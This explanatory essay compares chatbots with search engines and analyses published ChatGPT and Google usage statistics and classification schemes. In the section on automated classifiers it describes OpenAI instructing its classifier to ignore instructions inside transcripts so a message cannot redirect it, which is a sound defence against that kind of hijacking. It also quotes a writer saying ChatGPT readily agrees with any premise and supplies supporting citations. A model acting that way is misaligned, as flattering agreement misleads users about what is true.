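# Are chatbots more than a better search engine? What people use them for, and how to judge the evidence

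## The claim, the two tools, and what would test it

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to what a user types, says or uploads. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text, trained on a very large body of writing. Many people now ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask Google, so people often describe chatbots as better search engines, quicker and more conversational but the same sort of tool. Others think chatbots do work that no search engine could.

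In one day, a person might ask when the next train to the city leaves and which of two mortgages would suit her better. She might then paste in an angry letter to her broadband company and ask for a calmer version, and later ask for a small program to rename several hundred photographs by date. Late at night, she might write that she is worried about her father's health and cannot sleep.

A search engine could have fully answered the train request, since the timetable is on the web, but only partly answered the mortgage question. It would have found lenders' rates, guides and calculators, and she would have had to enter her own figures. Suppose both loans are for $200,000 with the rate fixed for two years, one at 4.2% with a $1,000 fee and the other at 4.5% with no fee. The lower rate saves her about $1,200 in interest over the two years, or about $200 after the fee. No web page has that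 calculation, though it is easy once you know what to calculate.

For the letter, a search would have returned templates, not a letter with her own dates and grievances in it. The photograph program is harder to classify. Somebody has probably published a script that does nearly this, and a person who can code would find it and adapt it in a few minutes, but it wouldn't help someone who can't. For the message at night, a search engine would have offered pages about insomnia when she wanted a reply. So whether a chatbot is standing in for a search engine depends on the request, and sometimes on who is making it.

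### What a search engine does

A search engine finds documents that already exist. Google's guide for website owners divides how search works into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawling comes first because the web has no central register of its pages. A program called Googlebot follows links from pages it has already fetched to find new ones, and site owners can also submit lists of addresses. Googlebot doesn't reach every page, because some owners forbid it and some pages require a login.

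Indexing software then analyzes the text, title, images and video on each page, groups near-identical pages together and picks the most representative one. It may store that page in the index, a very large database, along with signals such as the page's language and the country it concerns. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of web pages. When someone types a query, the engine looks for matches in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors. These can include the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Traditionally, the engine returns the results as a list of links.

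A search engine can return only what somebody has already written and put where a crawler can reach it. The user still has to open and read the links, judge which to believe, and combine what they find.

### What a chatbot does

A language model keeps only patterns from its training text, stored in numbers called parameters, and has no such list of documents. During training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Further training steers it toward useful replies. To answer, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token given the conversation so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

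This means a model can write a new letter, but it can also give the time of a train that does not run.

Because of that weakness, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) warned in April 2023 against using ChatGPT as a search engine. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, he called this one of the most pervasive mistakes he saw people make. He borrowed the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed image that keeps the general picture but loses the exact detail. One small model of the time, LLaMA 7B, fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file, which can hold a great deal but not every fact. Willison added that ordinary search lets a reader compare sources that disagree, while a model may blend them into a kind of average. He granted that many queries worked fine anyway, but he thought it was better to use the model as a "calculator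 for words", where the user supplies the facts and the model summarizes them, extracts from them or rewords them.

On this account, the claim that chatbots are *only* a better search engine would have been wrong in 2023, because ChatGPT was a worse search engine than Google and a good tool for a different job.

### How chatbots learned to search, and search engines to write

Chatbots can now search the web. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard could already do this in 2023. The model outputs a search request, and the surrounding software runs it through a search engine and copies the results into the model's input, out of the user's sight. The model then generates its answer from this expanded input. Early versions were still unreliable. Willison caught both Bing and Bard adding invented details to passages that should have come entirely from the search results.

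Two years later, Willison (2025) reported in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* that such systems had become useful to him. He singled out one difference in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which could search during their reasoning (the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer). If the results were poor, the model could try a new query instead of giving a bad answer. He suspected that this takes a strong model, because so much of the web is spam and earlier systems had been too easily fooled by it.

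By September, Willison (2025) had withdrawn the old advice. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, he wrote that "Don't use chatbots as search engines" had been great advice for years, "until it wasn't". When he asked ChatGPT to rank British supermarkets by how upmarket they are, it ran seven searches and consulted 27 web addresses in about a minute. When he asked for the official name of the University of Cambridge, it generated the right answer in its reasoning and then searched anyway, which gave him a page to cite.

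His longest example began with a restaurant in Exeter that seemed to run back into a cliff. ChatGPT found that builders had cut the quayside premises into the sandstone in the 1820s and 1830s. It then drew a useless map, searched for a plan of the vaults, and reported that one probably existed in an archaeological study from 2000 that was not online. A search engine can't help further at that point, but ChatGPT went on, in the same conversation, to draft an email asking the archivists for a copy.

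In another case, search was only part of the task. Willison pasted in a program that used an outdated Google software library and asked for a version using the replacement, whose name he had not looked up. The model found the replacement, which was newer than its training data, read the upgrade instructions and returned working code in 21 seconds.

Willison is an expert user who chose his own examples, so his posts show that the tools can work like this, but not how often they do for other people. Chatbots that search still make errors, though of a different kind. Willison's *36 posts tagged “ai-assisted-search”* includes a case from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims. Google's AI Mode usually handled a familiar piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally presented it as true. In those wrong answers, the model had accurately summarized false pages rather than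 inventing claims. Another writer, Ben Stolovitz, found that chatbots reliably turned up primary sources he had missed, but he still distrusted them because ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations to support it.

These chatbots still rely on search engines. OpenAI's o3 used Bing. In March 2025 Anthropic listed Brave Search as a supplier, and when Willison had Claude search for facts about pelicans, the ten results it cited were exactly the ones Brave returned. The chatbot adds to this by doing work the user used to do, including choosing the queries. In August 2026 the tracking firm Promptwatch saw the share of ChatGPT's queries that use the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to a named website, rise from under 0.5% to 16 or 17% for the prompts it monitors.

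Search engines have meanwhile moved toward chatbots. Google's AI Overviews are short, model-written summaries at the top of some search results. Its AI Mode is a conversational form of Search, in which a model runs the searches, writes an answer with links and takes follow-up questions. Google also has a separate chatbot, the Gemini app, which competes directly with ChatGPT. In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, more than 1 billion for AI Mode and more than 900 million for the Gemini app (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The app had 950 million by July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and passed 1 billion in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

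The three groups overlap, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once. An AI Overview appears whether or not the user wanted one, so the largest figure partly reflects Google's page design. A monthly user may have opened the app only once, and Rijo notes that the October results gave no figure for daily use. Pichai said then that people were using the Gemini app "to do things" as well as to ask questions, but a count of users can't show that. Google's own researchers have started to study what people request. *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classifies nearly 15 million interactions with the company's AI products, but it excludes AI Overviews, the product with the most users.

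Search engines and chatbots are merging. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes a single path from a question, to a results page with an AI Overview, to a follow-up in AI Mode. By October, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Google was folding traditional Search into the same experience. Queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involved voice, images or documents. Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, offered an explanation in GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026): "They're asking the question that they really have." In May Pichai announced that Search would also build interactive visuals to suit a question and, for paying subscribers at first, custom trackers and dashboards.

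"Search engine" can now mean either Google Search as it stands in late 2026, which includes a chatbot, or the older kind of tool, which returns links to pages that other people wrote. The claim that a chatbot is a better search engine is meaningful only if it refers to the older kind, because we learn almost nothing by comparing a chatbot with a product that contains one.

### Three claims in one sentence

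The claim that a chatbot is "only a better search engine" can mean at least three things. It can be about use, meaning that people mostly ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines. It can be about economic value, meaning that chatbots add little to what search already gave people. Or it can be about intelligence, meaning that chatbots only find and reword what humans have already written.

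Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so people shouldn't infer one from another, as they tend to. Suppose nine requests in ten are like the train time and the tenth is for a working program that would have cost $500 to commission. The claim about use is then roughly right and the claim about value badly wrong. The same holds if every request is a plain lookup but takes one minute instead of ten, since the saved minutes add up over a billion users. Conversely, people might ask mainly for limericks and birthday messages, which no search engine could have written, but care so little about the results that the economic value is close to zero.

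Neither what people ask a chatbot to do nor how useful it is to them is a good measure of its intelligence. A log of requests records what people wanted, so if users only ever asked for recipes, the log wouldn't show that the system could do original mathematics. A pocket calculator gives correct answers that appear on no web page and has saved a great deal of labor, without anyone concluding that it thinks.

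### What would test them

Five tests bear on these claims, and they build on one another.

1. What do people ask for? This means taking a large sample of requests and sorting them into lookups that an existing page could satisfy, open-ended exploration, requests to produce something, and conversation for its own sake. If nearly everything is lookup, the claim about use is right.

2. Do people search less once they have a chatbot? If the chatbot is a replacement, their searches should fall. The blurred boundary makes this harder to measure than it sounds. Query growth at Google had reached its highest rate in five years by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Pichai had already credited AI Mode with adding to the total in July. If questions typed into AI Mode count as searches, some of that growth is chatbot use under another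 name.

3. How do the two tools compare on the same task? An experimenter can assign people at random to a chatbot or a traditional search engine, give them all the same question, and measure how long they take and how often they are right. Without a comparison like this the word "better" is an assumption.

4. What gets done that a search could not have returned? The rewritten letter qualifies, and so does Willison's upgraded program. The most telling cases are tasks that the user could not, or would not, have done at all without the model. These also bear on the claim about intelligence, which the counts of requests and searches hardly touch.

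5. What is the difference worth? The right comparison is with whatever the person would have done otherwise. For the train time that is a few seconds on the operator's website. For the photograph program it might be an afternoon of renaming files by hand, or leaving them as they were. Usage records cannot supply this figure alone: as Iscenko and colleagues caution, a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user saved any time or got what they came for.

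## How to sort requests into lookup, exploration, production and conversation

In 2002, long before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Andrei Broder sorted web searches into three kinds according to the user's purpose. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular website, such as their bank's. In an informational search, they want information they expect to find on some page. In a transactional search, they want to do something on the web, such as buy a ticket or download a file. Others have since adapted the scheme to shopping, images and legal cases, as *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (Kilian and Elsweiler, 2026) recounts.

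Gary Marchionini, who studied how people look for information, divided search differently in 2006, into lookup, learning and investigation. A lookup has a definite answer. In learning, people read and compare several sources to understand something. Investigation is a longer effort of analysis, evaluation and planning. He called learning and investigation exploratory search and noted that they usually contain lookups. For example, someone choosing a mortgage looks up interest rates along the way.

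Neither scheme has a place for a request to write a letter, or for a user who only wants to talk. To judge whether chatbots replace search, four categories are enough:

- Lookup is a request that an existing web page could satisfy.
- Exploration is a series of questions that someone asks to learn about, compare or decide something, without being able to name the answer in advance.
- Production is a request for an output made for the user, such as an edited letter, a program or a finished task.
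- Expressive use is conversation in which the user shares feelings, chats or plays a role without asking for information or an output.

### The schemes behind the published figures

Companies and researchers who publish usage figures chose other categories to suit their own purposes. The best known come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sorts each message by what the user wanted. OpenAI publishes the full instructions for classifying messages in the data dictionary for its usage statistics. Asking means "seeking information or advice" that will help the user to be better informed or make better decisions. Doing covers "requests for output that is created primarily by the model". Expressing covers messages that are "neither asking for information, nor for the chatbot to perform a task".

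Asking is the difficult category to sort. OpenAI's examples range from "Who was president after Lincoln?" to what to look for in a health plan. The definition would also cover a question about which of two plans suits a user with three regular prescriptions. A search engine easily handles the Lincoln question but leaves the user to do most of the work of comparing the two plans. A high share of Asking could therefore include a lot of lookup or very little.

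OpenAI also gives each message one of 24 topics, which it groups into seven.

| Group | Topics in it | A sample message from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking Information | specific information; products for sale; cooking and recipes | "What is regenerative agriculture?" |
| Practical Guidance | how-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care | "How do black holes work?" |
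| Writing | editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing; translation; arguments or summaries; fiction | "Please shorten this paragraph." |
| Technical Help | calculation; data analysis; programming | "Calculate the square root of 144." |
| Multimedia | creating an image; analyzing an image; making or finding other media | "What does this sign say?" |
| Self-Expression | greetings and chitchat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role-play | "Do you like ice cream?" |
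| Other/Unknown | questions about the model; other; unclear | "Who made you?" |

The label for specific information comes closest to lookup, since OpenAI defines it as information "typically found on websites".

Iscenko and colleagues at Google were interested in whether AI takes over people's jobs, so they sorted work conversations into five intents by how much of the task the user hands over. In Task Automation, the AI does all or a major part of the core task from end to end. In Partial Drafting and Generation, it produces a substantial draft, template or component that the user still has to edit heavily, fill with data or fit into something larger. Review and Refinement is mainly editing or checking documents that people wrote. In Ideation and Strategy, the user works with the AI as a "thought partner", for example to pull several sources together and discuss how they apply to a business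 problem. Information Retrieval and Learning covers factual answers and tutorials related to a task.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly sorts conversations into two broad classes, automation and augmentation. In automation, the user delegates a whole task or mostly passes back results, such as error messages, until the output works. In augmentation, the user refines something with the model, learns from it, or has it check their own work.

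Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use the scheme closest to the older research on search. Their dataset, *WILDSEEK*, contains 3,077 real, hand-labeled questions to chatbots. To find the questions, they first sorted messages into five intents: Info Seeking, Content Creation, Coding, Not English and No Request (greetings and incomplete messages). They then split Info Seeking into factoid queries, which a single verifiable source can settle, and analytical queries, which need reasoning beyond retrieval. They count requests for instructions, comparisons, predictions and advice as analytical.

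Set against the four categories, the schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Scheme | Lookup | Exploration | Production | Expressive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broder | Navigational; informational | Informational | No category | No category |
| Marchionini | Lookup | Learning; investigation | No category | No category |
| OpenAI, by intent | Asking | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
| OpenAI, by topic | Seeking Information; some Practical Guidance | Practical Guidance | Writing; Multimedia; most Technical Help | Self-Expression |
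| Iscenko and colleagues, work only | Information Retrieval and Learning | Ideation and Strategy; Information Retrieval and Learning | Task Automation; Partial Drafting and Generation; Review and Refinement | No category |
| Anthropic | Augmentation (learning) | Augmentation (learning) | Automation; the rest of augmentation | No category |
| Ceron and colleagues | Info Seeking, factoid | Info Seeking, analytical | Content Creation; Coding | Part of No Request |

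Many of these cells are approximate. Broder's transactional searches have no cell, because a user who searches for a shop still has to make the purchase. OpenAI's label for other media covers both "Find me a podcast about ancient history" and a request to write slides for a tax conference, so it mixes lookup with production. Its relationships label includes both a user who is happy about a promotion and one who wants to know what to do for a tenth anniversary. Anthropic's classes cut across the four categories, since a user can delegate a trivial lookup as completely as a large program.

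"Analytical" doesn't quite match exploration either, because Ceron and colleagues count instructions as analytical, and a single page can explain how to change a tire. They also seem to apply the category inconsistently. "How do I calculate the VAT of a shopping list in the Philippines?" is a request for a procedure, but they list it as an example of a factoid query.

### A rule for sorting requests by hand

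Three questions, asked in order, will sort most requests.

1. Does the user want any information or output? If not, it is expressive use.

2. Could an existing page have satisfied the request, and how much work would have been left after finding it? If the user would only have had to read the page, the request is a lookup, even when it is worded as an order. If the result depends on something only the user has, such as a draft, a set of bills or the details of their own case, no existing page could have been enough.

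3. For everything else, does the user want to understand or decide something, or to have something made? The first is exploration and the second is production.

Exploration normally takes several questions, but chatbot users often put them all in one message. A single message counts as exploration if answering it with a search engine would take several searches.

Here is the rule applied to ten requests. Some are OpenAI's own sample messages.

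| Request | Would an existing page do? | Does it depend on the user's own material? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What was the inflation rate last year?" | Yes | No | Lookup |
| "How can I replace a flat tire?" | Yes, after a few minutes' reading | No | Lookup |
| "Summarize the Book of Matthew." | Yes, there are many summaries | No | Lookup |
| "Which of these two health plans would cost me less, given my prescriptions?" | Only in part; the user would have to do the sums | Yes | Exploration |
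| "Which quiet towns within an hour of Lyon could I afford to rent in?" | No; it would take many pages and some comparing | Yes, a budget | Exploration |
| "Rewrite this email to make it more formal." | No | Yes, the email | Production |
| "Extract companies, people, and dates from this text into CSV." | No | Yes, the text | Production |
| "I'm so happy about my promotion!" | The user isn't asking for anything | No | Expressive use |
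| "What are the pros and cons of living in France?" | Perhaps | Perhaps | Disputed: lookup or exploration |
| "Give me a detailed prompt for generating cinematic portraits of a young man" | Perhaps | No | Disputed: exploration or production |

OpenAI's topic scheme classifies a request to summarize the Book of Matthew as Writing, because the model composes the summary. But a reader could have found an equally good summary, which is what matters when comparing chatbots with search.

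Reasonable people differ about the last two. The question about France comes from Ceron and colleagues, who call it analytical because a good answer has to compare and judge. But dozens of websites list the pros and cons of living in France. Any of them would satisfy someone who is merely curious, but not someone deciding whether to move there with two children, and both people would type the same question.

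The request for an image prompt comes from *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform that sorts user intents into Task Execution, Socialization and Knowledge Exploration. The researchers chose Knowledge Exploration because the user was seeking guidance for making a picture later and had not asked for the picture itself. Production seems the better label, since the user wants text to copy and use, like a cover letter. But a ready-made prompt from a website might have served the user just as well, which would make the request a lookup.

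### How an automated classifier works

Nobody can sort millions of messages by hand, and companies don't want staff reading private conversations. Most published figures therefore come from a classifier, a language model instructed to assign each message or conversation to a category.

OpenAI removes personal details from a sample of messages and gives the model a transcript with the category definitions and some examples. The model has to classify the user's last message and reply with only the category name. OpenAI also tells it not to follow any instructions in the transcript, because a transcript might end with "Rewrite this email" and the model might rewrite the email instead of classifying the message.

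The model also needs context, because a message such as "now make it shorter" is unclear by itself. Chatterji and colleagues gave it the ten messages before the one it was labeling. They didn't label whole conversations because many people keep one conversation going indefinitely and switch subjects within it.

Ceron and colleagues used their hand-labeled questions to train three smaller models, one each for intent, risky subject matter and the factoid–analytical split, and then ran them on more than 1.8 million messages. Google's pipeline summarizes each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters, and labels a summary of each cluster. This protects privacy, but the model that assigns intent has no access to what any one person typed.

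### How well the labels agree with human judgment

To check a classifier, researchers have people label a sample of the same messages and compare the results. The share of labels that match can be misleading, because two labelers will often agree by luck when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a person and a classifier both label 100 messages as Asking or Doing. Each uses Asking 80 times and Doing 20 times, and they agree on 80 messages. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen Asking 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both Doing 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68 messages. Kappa is therefore (0.80 −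 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.6.

For the 2025 ChatGPT study, people labeled 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, agreement between the human labelers (kappa) was only 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality, meaning how satisfied the user seemed. When people disagree this much, a classifier has no settled answer to match. Differences of a few percentage points between topics are therefore weak evidence, and the satisfaction labels are close to useless.

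*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides an outside test of Asking, Doing and Expressing, using complete chat histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the two researchers labeled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55, which implies that chance alone would have produced a match about 58% of the time. The researchers call this agreement substantial, but the most commonly used scale for kappa would class it as moderate. Kappa ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. A separate classifier for work, coursework and personal use had a much higher kappa of 0.82.

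Nearly all the classifier's weakness was in the Expressing category. It caught 78% of the conversations that the human reader considered expressive, but only 35% of the conversations it labeled Expressing were correct. Suppose a classifier with those error rates labels 20 out of 100 conversations Expressing. About 7 of those labels would be correct, and since those 7 are 78% of the true total, the true total would be about 9. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their figure for Expressing as a noisy upper bound.

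These results don't directly measure how well OpenAI's classifier performs, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella changed the scheme. They redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, added an Other category, and gave each conversation the label that most of its messages had received. Small changes like these are common. On its statistics website, OpenAI now describes Expressing as voicing views or feelings without seeking information or action. That is narrower than the "neither" in its original instructions, which fits a bare "ok, thanks" better.

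A good kappa for one set of labels doesn't show that another set is reliable. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's scheme to Australian conversations, but the kappa of 0.715 they reported is for their own ten subject labels, such as housing and immigration. They also describe work-related requests as including academic ones, while OpenAI's instructions refer only to work or employment, so a student's essay could count as work in their study but not in OpenAI's.

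### Where the labels mislead

Many conversations have more than one purpose. Simon Willison's conversation about the restaurant in the Exeter cliff began with questions about its history and ended with an email to an archive. If each message is labeled separately, the conversation is mostly exploration with one piece of production. A single label for the whole conversation would miss the production if it were based on the most common message label, or the exploration if it were based on the last message. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that Google's clusters can also mix purposes, and they call their intent labels preliminary.

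A single message can also mix purposes. One of the two researchers behind the four-country study read 400 conversations that the classifier had labeled Expressing. In nearly all of them, the user wanted information, advice or a task done, and the personal details made the request specific. A Nigerian user, for example, asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then went silent. Using the Expressing share to measure how many people chat for company would count this user among them.

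Another common mistake is to use a topic label to answer a question about purpose. "What is regenerative agriculture?" and "How do black holes work?" are both lookups, since an encyclopedia page would answer either. But OpenAI classifies the first as Seeking Information and the second as tutoring, which falls under Practical Guidance. Anyone who counts only Seeking Information as competing with search will therefore miss many lookups.

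The wording of a request doesn't always show its purpose. Kilian and Elsweiler interviewed eight clerks at Munich Airport's information desks and collected 720 questions from travelers. Some people who asked "Where is…?" wanted the name of a place, and others wanted directions. The clerks could usually tell which, because they knew what the traveler was trying to do. The categories took that knowledge into account, and an outside assessor sorted 147 of the questions into 20 categories with a kappa of 0.84, so having many categories doesn't have to mean poor agreement. Chatbot logs often lack this information about what the user was trying to do.

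The companies that sell chatbots designed most of these categories. A scheme that has to work for hundreds of millions of users is bound to be coarse. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that Practical Guidance doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they let software group the conversations without preset categories, it produced clusters for earning money online in India and Pakistan and for religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

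Where a boundary is drawn can matter more than the number of categories. Google's finding that people rarely use its AI to automate skilled office work depends on the line between "Task Automation" and "Partial Drafting and Generation". The two are defined by whether the user still has to do substantial work on the draft. Google can't observe what users do with a draft after they leave the chatbot, so it has to rely on its classifier's guess.

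## What people ask ChatGPT for, counted by message

Only OpenAI can count ChatGPT messages directly, and it has published two counts, the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* and a monthly series called OpenAI Signals. Chatterji and other members of OpenAI's economic research team wrote the study with the Harvard economist David Deming. They took one random message from each of 1.1 million sampled conversations dated between May 15, 2024 and June 26, 2025, according to deBanked's *People Are Using AI as a Replacement for Search*. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a total of 1.5 million conversations for the study. All the messages came from consumer plans, and no researcher read them.

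Over the whole period, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Asking and Doing were about equal in mid-2024. By June 2025, Asking had reached 51.6%, Doing had dropped to 34.6% and Expressing had risen to 13.8%, according to figures that the search-marketing firm seoClarity took from the study.

By topic, Practical Guidance made up 28.3% of messages, Writing 28.1% and Seeking Information 21.3%, together nearly 80%. Tutoring alone made up 10.2% of all messages, about as much as editing (10.6%), while programming made up only 4.2%.

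### What the study concluded about search

Chatterji and colleagues wrote that Seeking Information "appears to be a very close substitute for web search", as quoted in Search Engine Journal. They also took Writing, the most common use at work, as evidence that chatbots can do something search engines can't. People can get information and advice from either tool, but only the chatbot will produce a document, a program or a spreadsheet.

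Both conclusions are reasonable, but they are based on the content of the messages, not on what users would have done without ChatGPT. One of OpenAI's sample messages for Seeking Information is a question about Marie Curie's main contributions to science. People certainly type that into Google, but we can't tell from the message whether this user would have done so, asked a friend, or not bothered.

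The conclusion about Writing depends on how much of it involves the user's own material, because requests to change the user's text are the clearest cases of work that search can't do. According to National Review, the study puts this share at about two-thirds of Writing messages, with the rest asking for new text. That looks a little high. Editing (10.6% of all messages) and translation (4.5%) make up 15.1 of Writing's 28.1 percentage points, or 54%. The rest of the two-thirds is probably summaries, which the study describes as work on text that the user provides. But the classifier's instructions define the summary label as arguments and summaries on topics that the user has *not* provided in detail.

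Some translation requests are also lookups. One of OpenAI's sample messages is a request for "Good morning" in Japanese, which is on any phrasebook site. So it is safer to estimate that about half of Writing messages involve changing the user's own text. Much of the other half would still be hard to replace with a search.

### The count up to September 2026

On October 26, 2026, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extended the monthly series to September 2026. The series begins in July 2024 and covers one million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. The classifier's instructions are the same as in the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the 24 files and found large changes.

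| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical Help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that Seeking Information now accounts for about one message in five, roughly the same share as Writing. Self-Expression and requests that fit no other group together make up about 17% of messages.

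The number of Writing messages sent to ChatGPT rose even though their share of all messages fell. The 2025 study found that work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025. Since 53% of messages were unrelated to work at the start, the total grew about 5.8-fold (0.47 × 3.4 + 0.53 × 8). Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages over roughly the same year, so the number of Writing messages almost quadrupled (5.8 × 24 ÷ 36). Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24% of messages, so its volume grew about tenfold. Technical Help fell from nearly 12% to 5%, but its volume more than doubled.

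Part of the shift comes from who is using ChatGPT. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages sent by users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. The share from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. The payment plan also matters. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% of those on Go, a low-cost plan, were unrelated to work. If OpenAI adds users mainly on those plans, the share of messages about work will fall even if nobody changes their habits.

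With a million messages sampled a month, random sampling error is tiny. For a share of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000,000), or 0.04 percentage points. OpenAI adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out whether a particular message was in the sample. It also withholds any cell with 100 or fewer messages. The noise can distort figures for small groups but barely affects global shares.

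The classifier is a much bigger source of error. OpenAI checked it on conversations from WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that WildChat has too many expert users and many near-identical prompts that appear to be generated by software. The classifier could therefore be more or less accurate on ordinary conversations than it was on WildChat.

### Why information seeking grew less in the newer data

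In the 2025 study, Seeking Information's share of messages rose by ten percentage points in about a year. Southern notes that the increase in Signals is smaller. The share is also lower in Signals, at about 20% in September 2026, compared with 24% in the study more than a year earlier. OpenAI drew the two samples differently, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that people had begun to look things up less.

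For the 2025 study, researchers sampled conversations, then picked one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, so a conversation with forty messages has forty chances of being included. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which accompanied an earlier version of Signals, gives this as one reason the shares differ.

Suppose five conversations are lookups with one message each, and five are letter-writing sessions with nine messages each. The study's method counts conversations, so lookups are 5 out of 10, or 50%. The Signals method counts messages, so the same lookups are 5 out of 50, or 10%. If there are five more one-message lookups, the lookup share rises 17 points to 67% (10 out of 15) under the study's method, but only 8 points to 18% (10 out of 55) under the Signals method.

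So the sampling method could explain both the lower level and the smaller rise, provided that lookups are usually shorter than other conversations. That seems likely, though OpenAI doesn't address it in its explanation. The two sources also used different models to classify messages, GPT-5 for the 2025 study and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the earlier version of Signals. With version 3.0, OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and revised the figures for earlier months. Non-work messages start at 48.4% in the revised series, in July 2024, but at 53% in the study, in June 2024. Joining the study's figures to those in Signals would therefore create false trends.

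### How much of this is search?

The share of messages that resemble searches depends on which categories count as search. A narrow definition includes only Seeking Information. A middle one adds how-to and health questions, which people also used to type into Google. A wide one includes everything OpenAI labels Asking.

For mid-2025, the narrow figure is 24% and the wide one is 52%, both straight from the study. The middle figure takes a few steps:

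1. Practical Guidance was about 29% of messages in mid-2025.
2. Over the study's whole period, tutoring was 10.2 of the category's 28.3 points. The other three labels (how-to, health and creative ideas) therefore made up 18.1 points, or 64% of the category.
3. Taking 64% of 29% gives about 19 points. Adding the 24 points of Seeking Information gives 43%.

This is an upper limit, because it still includes requests for creative ideas, such as names for a coffee shop.

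For September 2026, the narrow figure is about 20%. If tutoring still makes up the same share of Practical Guidance, the middle figure is at most 20 + (0.64 × 28.1), or 38%.

The wide figure, which counts all Asking messages, was an estimated 48% in September 2026, based on each topic's share of messages. In the 2025 study, about 90% of Seeking Information messages were Asking, as were 70% of Practical Guidance and half of Technical Help. Applied to the September 2026 shares, those rates give 18, 20 and 2 percentage points, or 40 in total. The remaining topics made up 47% of messages in September 2026. About 17% of messages on those topics were Asking in mid-2025, which adds another 8 points.

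| Definition | Mid-2025 study | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: Seeking Information | 24% | about 20% |
| Middle: plus how-to and health | at most 43% | at most 38% |
| Wide: all Asking | 52% | about 48% (estimate) |

The estimate assumes people ask as often within each topic as they did in 2025. It may be slightly high, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that Asking's share gradually declined in the chat histories they collected from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's files list intent separately for work and non-work messages, so the measured total for September 2026 is 0.322 times the work figure plus 0.678 times the non-work figure.

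Because of the sampling change, the drop from the middle column to the right-hand one isn't evidence of a decline. The differences between the rows are more informative. The wide definition gives a figure more than twice as large as the narrow one, and that difference is larger than any change in the shares of Seeking Information or Practical Guidance in two years.

None of the three definitions is quite right. The narrow one leaves out lookups classified as tutoring but includes a request to recommend a good laptop for under $1,000, which would take several searches and some thought. The wide one counts personal advice as search. The wider definitions also don't include everything in the narrower ones, since about one in ten Seeking Information messages isn't classified as Asking.

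Still, it is hard to get the share of search-like messages much above half. Under the narrow and middle definitions, the count contradicts the claim that people *mostly* ask ChatGPT what they used to ask a search engine. The wide definition puts the share at about half, which is too close to settle the claim either way.

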